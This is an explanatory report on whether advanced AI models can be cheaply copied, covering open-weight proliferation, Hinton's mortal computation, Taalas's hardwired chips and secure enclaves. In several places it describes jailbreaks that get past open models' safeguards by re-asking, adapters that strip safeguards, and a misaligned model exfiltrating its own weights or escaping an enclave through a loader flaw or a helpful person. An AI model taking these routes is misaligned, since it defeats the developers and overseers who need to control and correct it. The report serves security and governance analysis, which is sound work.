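# What changes for safety and governance if advanced AI models cannot be cheaply copied

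## How AI models are copied now, and what could stop it

Once trained, the AI model behind a chatbot or coding agent is a file containing a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other and run as many sessions of the model as their computers allow. Much of the thinking about AI safety and governance assumes that models can be copied this easily. Easy copying is why developers fear theft so much, and why a company that publishes a model cannot take it back.

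Copying AI models could become harder or more expensive. Engineers have wired a model permanently into a chip, some processors can keep a model unreadable to the machine's owner, and a draft security standard would keep the most valuable models inside one building. Scarcity, meaning that extra copies or sessions of a model are costly or impossible to make, could also arise because the best models cost too much to run in large numbers. Whether any of this would make advanced AI safer or easier to govern depends on which kind of copying it stops and who it stops from copying.

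### Weights, training and inference

Engineers call the numbers in the file weights, or parameters. A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. The computer turns the tokens into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

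Training sets the model's weights. The computer starts with random values, predicts the next token in a huge collection of writing, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of these steps, and further rounds that reward good answers, the developer freezes the weights. Using the finished model to produce output, called inference, normally doesn't change them, so every session starts from the same numbers and a copy of the weights behaves the same as the original.

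An instance is one running session doing one stream of work, such as a conversation with one person or an agent repairing one program. Training and inference both use compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform.

### Three things that go by the name of copying

The simplest way to copy a model is to duplicate its weights file. The file's size is the number of weights times the storage each one takes, so a trillion weights at one byte (eight bits) each take up a terabyte. Ergo, which Amazon released for anyone to download on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists its three versions at 2.22 terabytes (sixteen bits per weight), 1.17 terabytes (eight bits) and 626 gigabytes (four bits). A portable drive can hold any of them. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, a speed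 many homes now have.

Running the result at a useful speed takes expensive hardware, because the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ring-1T-FP8*, a set-up guide from the makers of a popular free program for running models, lists eight Nvidia H200 chips, or eight of AMD's MI300X class, for a model of about a trillion weights at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have room for the weights and about an eighth more for the working data of each session. Chips of this kind sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so the server costs hundreds of thousands before electricity. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, at 3 trillion weights, which at one byte each would need three such servers.

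Efficient model design reduces computation more than it reduces memory use. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for any one token, but it may use a different selection for the next token, so all the weights must be in memory.

Starting another instance is therefore separate from copying the file and has its own cost. One set of weights in memory can serve many sessions at once because the chips process them in batches, and a customer who rents a model over the internet starts instances without ever handling the weights. A thief who has the file but no chips cannot start any. For the largest developers, too, copying the weights onto their machines adds almost nothing to what they spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from a research group that tracks the industry, puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the maker of the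 Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for training and research as well as for serving customers.

Another developer can also reproduce a model's abilities without copying its files, by training new weights until they do what the old ones did. This can be done independently or by distillation, which means training on the first model's outputs. The new model may have different weaknesses and unintended habits, and a fix for the original will not carry over to it. These differences hardly matter to someone who wants to use the model to break into a computer network.

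### Who might want a copy

An AI model's developer legitimately copies it more than anyone else does. It loads the same weights into every data centre it uses and starts as many instances as the available chips can run.

When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it cited customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, observes that Ergo is free to download but costs more to host oneself, which some businesses accept to keep their data in house. A model that is free to copy is also not necessarily easy to run. A technology-press report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says that Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, and that it is "a little unclear" how easily others will get it running at first.

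A criminal group or state intelligence service that wants to steal a model's weights has to get a file of something like a terabyte out of a guarded network unnoticed. A rival company may not need the file if it can put enough questions to the model and keep the answers. A model that works as an agent can operate computers, and if it is misaligned, meaning that it has aims or behaviour its developers did not intend, it might move its own weights to a machine outside their control. Security researchers call any such removal of the weights exfiltration, whether a thief or the model carries it out. In either case, the file is of little use without chips to run it on.

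### Open-weight models, where copying is already free

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, includes a few lines of code that fetch the weights and start the model. Only the price of chips limits the number of copies, so open-weight models are the baseline for judging any kind of scarcity.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that the publisher of an open model cannot, as the developer of a closed one can, watch for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are out, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private, unmonitored systems. The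 paper gives equal space to the benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, pay only for compute, do safety research that requires access to the weights, and build on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

It is fairly clear that the remaining safeguards are easy to get past. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks unaided. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The team works for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in how open models compare. But AISI, which has no models to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, asking again a few times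 was enough to get it to comply.

How far open models trail closed ones limits what scarcity of the closed ones can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

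The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), and the best closed models had since reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had used its own tasks and simulated networks and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two sets of tests differ too much to infer a trend from one to the other.

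Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open models in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, probably partly because public questions end up in training data. The gap also varies by task. In Amazon's own results, Kimi and Ergo both beat Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model, on a standard coding test. But on Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Kimi 13.1, against 60.1 for Opus 5.5 and 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

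Open models seem to trail closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the measure. These estimates count only released models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. So even perfect protection of one company's weights would keep a given level of ability out of general circulation for less than a year, unless it also slowed the people who train open models.

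Delaying the spread of a model's abilities by even a few months can still be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and restricted it to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model with similar abilities arrived about five months later. The defenders then lost their head start. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

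People who favour openness answer that defenders get the same tools. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The article also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems to be right about speed, at least, because a hospital has to install a fix on every machine, while an attacker needs to find only one that lacks it.

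### Four barriers and five questions

Four kinds of barrier could make copying harder. A manufacturer can build a model into its hardware, making the weights part of the chip's physical structure. A developer can lock a model to approved machines by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to processors whose identity it has verified. An operator can confine the weights to a site with guards and network limits. Or a model may cost so much to run that few people can afford many instances, even if the file is free.

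| Barrier | Duplicating the weights file | Starting another instance |
|---|---|---|
| Built into hardware | Very hard from the chip alone, though the developer may keep the original file | Needs spare capacity on an existing chip, or another chip from the factory |
| Locked to approved machines | Easy, but the copy is useless without the key | Possible only on approved machines |
| Confined to a site | Easy inside, hard to carry out | Limited to the chips on the site |
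| Costly to run | Easy | Limited by chips and money |

None of the four prevents a rival from reproducing the abilities, so long as outsiders can question the model and keep its answers.

Five questions apply to every case, and open-weight models already provide answers to compare against. The question about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous ability to more people, firms or states, is who gets the ability and how soon. With open weights, everyone who can pay for the compute gets it some months after the leading labs.

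The scale of misalignment depends on how many instances share a flaw and whether anyone can stop them all. Every copy of a model file has the same flaws. A developer that runs all the copies can replace them in an afternoon, but it can't replace copies that other people have downloaded.

A hospital or an army that holds its own copy of a model has more bargaining power with the supplier, because it does not have to fear that the supplier will withdraw the model or change its terms. If copying were impossible, the supplier could do both, but whoever controlled the chips running the model or the building that housed them would have leverage over the supplier.

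Accountability requires tracing a harm to a particular model and to the person who ran it. This is hard when identical copies run on private machines, and might be easier if each copy were tied to a known device.

Finally, incentives concern who will pay to train a model and what they can charge for it. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost 28 cents. A developer whose customers can switch to something that cheap has only those five months to earn back the cost of training.

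## Models built into their hardware: Hinton's mortal computation and the Taalas chip

There are two ways to build a model into its hardware. In the analog version, which the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, a machine would learn by adjusting its own imperfect parts, so its settings would work only in that machine. In the digital version, the factory fixes finished weights in a chip's wiring, so every chip of the same design holds the same model. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, showed a working chip of this kind in February 2026. The analog version would make a model much harder to copy than the digital version would, but it is also much further from use.

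### Mortal computation

Hinton set out the idea of mortal computation in a paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a method for training neural networks, and returned to it in lectures over the next few years. In the abstract of one lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he explains that digital chips need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but this lets any suitable chip run exactly the same model. Hinton calls a digital model immortal because it outlasts any particular computer.

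Analog computers represent numbers as physical quantities and use physical laws to do arithmetic on them. In one common design, each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how readily it lets current through, and each input is applied as a voltage. The current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from components that share an output wire add up. A grid of these components can do the multiplying and adding for a whole layer of a model at once, without fetching the weights from separate memory.

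Components that are nominally the same differ slightly when they leave the factory. Designers of digital hardware spend energy and money to make these differences irrelevant, but Hinton suggests using them. A learning procedure would adjust each device until its outputs were right, without needing an accurate description of how its parts behave. The resulting settings would suit only that device. What the device had learned would be lost when the hardware failed, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper that develops the idea, defines it in the same way, as computation in which software and hardware are inseparable and a program's knowledge, behaviour and quirks end with the machine.

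Backpropagation, the usual training method, suits such a machine poorly. It works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, which requires knowing how each component responds. The Forward-Forward algorithm only runs the network forwards, once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that an analog machine trained this way would not have to convert its signals to digital form for a backward pass.

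An owner could still move knowledge from an old analog machine to a new one by training the new machine to imitate the old one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education and calls it "a slow and painful process".

### Copies that pool what they learn

Digital copies can share what they learn far more directly. Suppose a developer loads the same model onto a thousand machines and gives each machine different data. Each one calculates a small change to every weight. Since weight number 5,000 does the same job in every copy, the developer can average the thousand proposed changes to it and apply the average everywhere:

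new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 1,000) ÷ 1,000

Once this is done for every weight, the copies are identical again and each has benefited from all the data. Averaging fails on analog machines that have each learned in their own way, because any given weight has a different function in each machine and the average is meaningless.

Imitation transfers much less information than averaging. For a model with a trillion weights, one round of averaging shares up to a trillion numbers, each already matched to the weight it should change. A student model that imitates a teacher gets at most one probability for each possible next token, perhaps a hundred thousand numbers, and its training procedure still has to work out which weights to adjust. Hinton credits pooling for chatbots' ability to learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract for his later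 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he describes digital networks as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". Both figures are rough comparisons, but AI companies already use pooling to train large models, spreading copies over many chips and combining their weight changes.

Copies of a model in service mostly do not pool what they learn, because their weights are frozen, though a developer can train a new version on records of their conversations. For now, pooled learning mainly makes training fast and does not join the copies in service into one constantly learning system.

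In a May 2023 lecture at Cambridge, Hinton argued that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). According to the Bristol abstract, digital models can also survive the total destruction of their hardware if somebody has stored their connection strengths, or weights. Hinton thinks that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, and that the most urgent research question is how to ensure it never wants to.

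Hinton proposed mortal computation to save energy, not to address that danger. He still expects digital computing to win, partly because backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. A developer that chose analog machines for safety would give up pooled learning while its competitors kept it. Any safety benefit would therefore probably require either very large energy savings or a rule that also bound competitors.

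### One machine, one safety test

If analog machines each learn separately, somebody has to test each one, because a test of one gives much weaker assurance about the others than it would for digital copies. A developer can test one digital copy and learn how the rest will behave under the same conditions.

Airbag manufacturers face a similar problem. They cannot set off every airbag before selling it, so they test a random sample. Suppose a company tests 300 analog machines and all of them pass. It can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of machines built and trained the same way would fail. If it then sells a million, as many as 10,000 could still be unsafe, and nobody would know which ones.

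The same variation has an advantage, because a fault or attack that depends on one device's quirks may not affect other devices. But machines that learn from the same data will still share many flaws, and a machine trained to imitate another will learn its mistakes along with its knowledge. A flaw found in one machine would therefore be a good reason to check the others for it, but one machine passing a test would be only weak evidence that the others were safe.

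A mortal machine would also be harder to investigate. Investigators can now copy a misbehaving model, retrain the copy, try to break it and start again from the original file, but they would have only one mortal machine to experiment on. However, neither a thief nor the model itself could send the model over a network, and destroying the device would destroy the model. Harm might also be easier to trace if no other machine behaved in exactly the same way. A hospital that owned such a machine would not have to worry about a supplier switching it off remotely, though it would have no backup if the machine broke.

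### Where analog hardware stands

The physical obstacle to copying is well established. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) attributes it to manufacturing variation between devices. Learning can work around this variation, but the resulting network is specialised for one device. In their review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty in hardware that researchers are building now. When engineers write the weights of a software-trained network into an analog grid, the conductances miss their intended values and accuracy falls, so they have to train, or at least fine-tune, the network on the particular system that will run it.

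Even then, the weights may drift during operation, in which case the owner has to recalibrate or retrain the machine from time to time. A machine that passed a safety test in January may have different weights by June, and recalibration changes them again, so the test result is valid only for a limited time.

Ulmann and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes analog computers, are optimistic about the technology but acknowledge its problems. The components are noisy and wear out with repeated writing. Converting signals between analog and digital form can take more energy and chip area than the analog calculation itself. Designers would like to keep signals analog throughout the network, but then errors build up from layer to layer. Some training methods suit the hardware. In one of them, equilibrium propagation, the circuit settles, its outputs are nudged towards the right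 answer, and it settles again. Each weight is then adjusted according to how the voltage across it differs between the two settled states. None of this work amounts to a large language model contained in a single analog device.

There is still a strong incentive to use analog hardware because it could make inference cheaper, and Ulmann and colleagues note that inference can account for more than 90% of a model's total energy and cost at scale. But customers who want cheap inference don't usually want an uncopyable model, and engineers treat the variation between devices as a defect. In analog circuits for solving equations, one way they address it is to restrict each component to a few clearly separated levels, such as sixteen for four bits, and combine several components for precision. When devices hold prescribed values more reliably, it is easier to write the same values into another device,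 so progress in analog computing may make models easy to copy again.

An approximate copy might also be good enough for a thief who only wants the model's abilities. In *Hinton*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer "the gears to ascension" (2023) accepts that an exact copy of the settings would behave differently in a new device. But the writer expects that someone could scan the chip, use another AI system to translate the scan for new hardware, and then complete the copy with imitation training. This should produce a closer copy than imitation training alone, though nobody has shown it on a large system.

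### The Taalas HC1

Taalas's HC1 chip also merges model and hardware, but it is fully digital and has none of the variation that Hinton wanted to exploit. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. An ordinary AI chip keeps the weights in memory and moves them to its calculating circuits for each new token, which takes time and most of the energy. The HC1's weights never move because they are part of the calculating circuits.

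The weights sit in mask ROM, a read-only memory. The stencils used to manufacture the chip, called masks, determine the stored data, so nobody can rewrite it afterwards. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. Taalas has kept the details secret. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can print in one piece. Its card draws about 200 watts.

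The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B much faster than rival hardware does. Bajic, in the company's launch announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The German technology site heise online reached almost 16,000 in the public demonstration. Its article, *AI inference cast in silicon*, lists about 230 for Nvidia's H200 on the same model and 1,936 for Cerebras, the fastest of the specialised rivals. The developer Simon Willison also tried the demonstration. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026), he explains that he didn't post a video because the response appeared so quickly that it would have looked like a screenshot.

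Speed for a single user exaggerates the chip's economic advantage, because an H200 can serve many people at once, each of them slowly. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about the chip, puts the cost per million tokens at 0.75 cents for the HC1, by Taalas's own estimate, and roughly two cents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips running comparable models. The HC1 is 74 times as fast as an H200 for a single user, but on those cost figures a Blackwell system is less than three times as expensive per token as the HC1. The cost ratio better indicates how many more instances the same money would buy.

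A finished chip can run only one model. To make a chip for another model, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than a hundred layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The company says it can produce working cards about two months after receiving a model's weights.

Some parts of the system can still be changed. The chip has ordinary rewritable memory, which holds the working data of each conversation, and users can change how much text the model takes into account. They can also load low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights whose results the chip adds to those of the fixed weights. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 fixed weights has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, with 131,072 entries in total. Adapters of this size, less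 than 1% of the original table, can noticeably change how a model behaves.

The first chip has obvious weaknesses. Taalas compressed the model's weights into a mixture of three-bit and six-bit numbers to make it fit, which Bajic concedes lowers its quality somewhat. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also more than a year and a half old when the chip launched, and it is small enough that a compressed version runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. Taalas planned to use standard four-bit numbers in its second-generation chip, the HC2, and to put a leading large model on it by this winter.

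AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, has since bought Taalas. It announced the agreement on 6 August and said it would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose AI chips (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on meeting certain conditions, according to a Korean news report, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD evidently thinks customers will accept fixed models for at least some work.

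### A trillion weights in silicon

The leading open-weight models are more than a hundred times larger than the one on the HC1. At eight billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, with a total area of about a tenth of a square metre. The Next Platform describes a server that takes ten HC1 cards and draws 2,500 watts, so the model would need thirteen servers, one of them half empty, and use about 31 kilowatts.

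The HC2 should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, which brings the number of chips needed for a model with one trillion weights down to 50. Paresh Kharya, the head of products at Taalas, told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". That is about right for one trillion weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion and would need 150 chips.

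Each of the 125 chips would hold a different part of the model, so the manufacturer would have to make 125 different versions of the two custom layers. The chips would also have to pass intermediate results along a chain. *Hardwired* calls this a categorically harder engineering problem than putting a small model on one chip, and Taalas had not demonstrated it when the article appeared. By contrast, a server of eight H200s can run one trillion-weight model and later load a different one.

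Dividing the model across 125 chips offers some security, because a thief who took a single chip would get only 1/125 of the weights, which would be useless alone. Running the model would require a complete set. A thief could carry off a box of 125 cards, but cards are much easier to count than copies of a file.

### Can anyone copy a hardwired model?

The owner of an HC1 cannot copy its model to another machine like a file, and has to get a second working chip from the factory. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post on the safety implications of such chips, treats this as an important difference from open-weight models, which one person can pass on to millions.

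But the developer still has the weights file after the chip is made, and has good reason to keep it, to run the model elsewhere or to build the next version. Taalas needs the weights to design the chip's two custom layers, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chip, needs the resulting patterns. A developer that hardwires a secret model therefore has to protect the same information at three companies instead of one. Secrecy isn't a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, because anyone can download its weights.

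A stolen chip can also reveal the model. Only two of the chip's layers differ from one model to the next, so those two must contain all the weights. Someone with an electron microscope and a lot of time could in principle strip the chip down, photograph the wiring and work out the weights. This would be far harder than copying a file, particularly while Taalas keeps its encoding secret, but the weights are digital, so a successful reading would give an exact copy. Reading Hinton's analog machine would not give such an exact copy.

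A thief who only wants to use the model doesn't need to read its weights out of the chip with a microscope. A stolen HC1 already includes the hardware to run the model, unlike a stolen weights file, and needs only an ordinary server and 200 watts. Anyone who owns the chip can also query it without limit, with no company watching for suspicious patterns or closing the account. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip would take about sixteen hours to generate a billion tokens for training an imitation of the model.

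A hardwired model would be hard to copy only if the developer destroyed the model's file, the chip designer and manufacturer deleted their data, and the chips resisted inspection. Commercial developers have no obvious reason to do all this, because they could then never repair the model or order more chips.

The chip makes instances cheaper to run. A fast reader takes in around five tokens a second, by the blog post's estimate, so one HC1 can generate text as fast as 3,400 such readers combined can read it. A server with ten of them could keep up with 34,000 readers while using about as much power as an electric oven. The chip's small rewritable memory may limit how many conversations it can hold at once, but it could still finish them very quickly one after another. The number of chips would strictly limit the number of instances, though that limit might be high.

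For now, the models that fit on a cheap chip are too weak for the worst uses. *AI baked into silicon* focuses more on manipulation, which takes less ability, and describes a scenario in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices and tampers with them to run a disinformation campaign. The manufacturer could not revoke access or see what the devices were doing. The post also suggests that a country could buy a million chips with a model suited to its language and public services, and rely on them without fear of being cut off. The seller would know that the chips could not run a military model instead. This seems plausible for routine administration, where an ageing model can remain useful for years.

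### When the flaw is in the silicon

The easiest way to fix a flawed model is to replace its file, which is impossible once the model is hardwired into a chip. All chips of one design share the flaw, like copies of a file, and the manufacturer cannot correct the weights in any of them. Digital hardwired chips therefore lack both the differences that might limit a failure to some analog machines and the quick repair available to a company that runs its own copies of a model.

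The operator may still be able to stop a model that is built into its hardware. Taalas designed the HC1 for data centres, where staff can shut down every card the same day if they accept the loss of service. They can also put a filter on the server in front of the chip to block dangerous requests or check answers before anyone sees them. Neither measure works for a chip in a toy or a pair of glasses that someone else owns.

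An adapter is the nearest thing to an update. The developer could train one to make the model refuse a certain kind of request and send it to everyone who has the chip, but owners would have to install it, and the original weights would still be there if they removed it. Adapters can also remove safeguards. On the HC1, loading adapters is an advertised feature, and anyone can prepare one on an ordinary computer because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public. According to the blog post, removing safeguards this way should be harder than altering an open-weight model, because an attacker would first have to break into the chip's memory. That does not apply to the HC1, but it may be true of a locked consumer device. Attacking a secret model would also be harder, because training an adapter efficiently requires the weights.

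Adapters also complicate accountability. After an accident, an investigator could establish exactly which fixed weights were in the chip, while no one can be sure of that with a file on a private computer. But the adapter might be lost, because the memory that holds it is erased when the power goes off.

If no patch is good enough, the manufacturer has to replace the chips or leave the flaw in place. Both have happened with older hardware. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. Intel eventually offered replacements to all owners and took a $475 million charge. In 2019 a security researcher published an attack on the read-only start-up code in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not correct that code in phones it had already sold, so they stayed vulnerable until their owners replaced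 them, though an attacker needed physical access to the phone.

Taalas's quick turnaround would shorten a recall, but new cards would still take about two months to make, and then somebody would have to ship and install them. The new design itself might be affordable. Kharya estimates that training a model costs a hundred times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes, so the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. Replacing millions of chips in consumer products would cost far more. *AI baked into silicon* observes that a frozen model benefits the makers of such products by giving customers a reason to buy a new device next year. Those companies may therefore be slow to offer free replacements.

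The blog post concludes that developers should test a model thoroughly before they put it into millions of chips, but notes that current tests are far from comprehensive. Digital hardwiring makes such testing worthwhile because one set of results covers every chip. The developer has to test the compressed version that will go into the silicon, since reducing the weights to three or four bits can change the model's behaviour. It can keep testing during the two months it takes to make the cards, but if it finds a serious flaw late in that period, it will have to decide whether to scrap the batch.

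## Secure enclaves: locking a model to approved machines

Encryption can tie an ordinary model file to particular machines without a custom chip. The developer sends out encrypted weights and gives the key only to approved machines. If the model turns out to have a flaw, the developer can send a corrected file the same way, which the maker of a hardwired chip cannot do.

Nvidia publishes a reference design for such deployments and presents it as a way to resolve a conflict between AI companies and their customers. The companies protect their best models by running them on machines they control, but customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals, often prefer to use their own machines. A locked model can run in the customer's building while its weights stay secret, and the developer does not see the questions or the answers.

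### From encrypted file to running model

Weights are easy to store and send in encrypted form, but running the model normally requires the chip to multiply the unencrypted numbers. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) considers them impractical for a large model. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere while the model runs.

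A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor where a program can read the weights but the machine's owner cannot. The hardware keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of the enclave's memory. It also turns off the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. Companies sell the technology as confidential computing.

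Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a hospital's server. At the factory, the chip manufacturer burns a secret signing key into each processor. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signature came from that processor, because nobody can produce the signature without the secret key.

The developer encrypts the weights with a separate model key and sends the hospital the encrypted file. The model key stays on a key server that the developer controls. The developer also supplies the program that loads and runs the model. When the hospital starts this program in an enclave, the processor calculates the program's fingerprint, a short number that would be different if even one character of the code had been changed.

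The next step is attestation. A checking service called the verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before, and the processor returns a signed statement:

statement = signature on (program fingerprint + firmware version + security settings + random number + enclave's public key)

In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier checks statements from the enclave and from the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's calculations. The enclave's statement includes a random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement, and a public key the enclave has just created. The enclave keeps the matching secret key in protected memory. The verifier compares the statements with a list of approved values and rejects the machine if a statement is out of date, the firmware (the chip's built-in software) is unfamiliar or a security feature is off.

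If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The hospital's administrators could intercept the message, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then uses the key to decrypt the weights and runs the model. Questions and answers can also be encrypted on their way to and from the enclave, so that the administrators cannot read those either. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, shows how users can benefit from the same check. In the system it describes, the user's computer requires proof that a remote AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 are both genuine and in protected mode before sending them anything.

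The program in the enclave handles secrets from both sides, and neither side has much reason to trust a program written by the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code and making sure the build process always gives an identical result, so that each party can build the program and compare fingerprints. Without these checks, a malicious program from the model's developer could expose the hospital's secrets. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that an enclave offers no protection against such a program.

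The key server becomes an obvious target. Using the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model is convenient, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could then change the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. A key server on the developer's premises avoids this but is difficult to build securely. The safest arrangement is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it out, which the research institute RAND requires for its two highest levels of security. For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs the key, and logging every use.

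Enclaves don't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The developer normally still has the original file, and one careless backup would defeat the lock. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready or training the model in an enclave, so that not even the developer's staff could read them. This would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself. The model could send text out of the enclave, but to get its weights out it would need a flaw in the loading program or a person willing to help.

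### What companies have deployed

Nvidia began shipping accelerators with these features in 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, and its two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin, also have them. Developers can connect an accelerator that lacks these features to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted.

Large models complicate this because they need many accelerators, and the links between them must be secure too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, protects 72 accelerators, 36 main processors and the links between them as a single unit. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to do this for a whole rack. The rack has more than enough memory for a model with a trillion weights.

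Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out enclaves, and Google announced in May 2025 that customers could use them with H100s. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets the developers of leading models rent entire servers from other companies without exposing the weights to those companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia lists some early users in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use Nvidia's chips to protect weights on customers' premises. Apple plans to use the chips in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The Canadian AI company Cohere sells a similar product, Model Vault Encrypted. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs is a design guide for such systems and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

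Apple's main concern is its users' privacy, but the same enclave can also protect a model's weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues to AI developers that if weights are readable only inside the enclave, stealing them requires breaking the protection that hides users' questions. Customers who pay for privacy may therefore also pay for some of the developer's security.

How much enclaves slow a model down is disputed. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is a best case. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier measurements of 10% to 20% more delay and gives this as the reason most inference still runs without enclaves. Both figures may be right, since a system can take longer over each answer and still produce nearly as many in total. Even a 2% loss is expensive for a large developer. If a company spent $10 billion a quarter on compute,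 all of it for inference, making up the loss would cost about $200 million a quarter.

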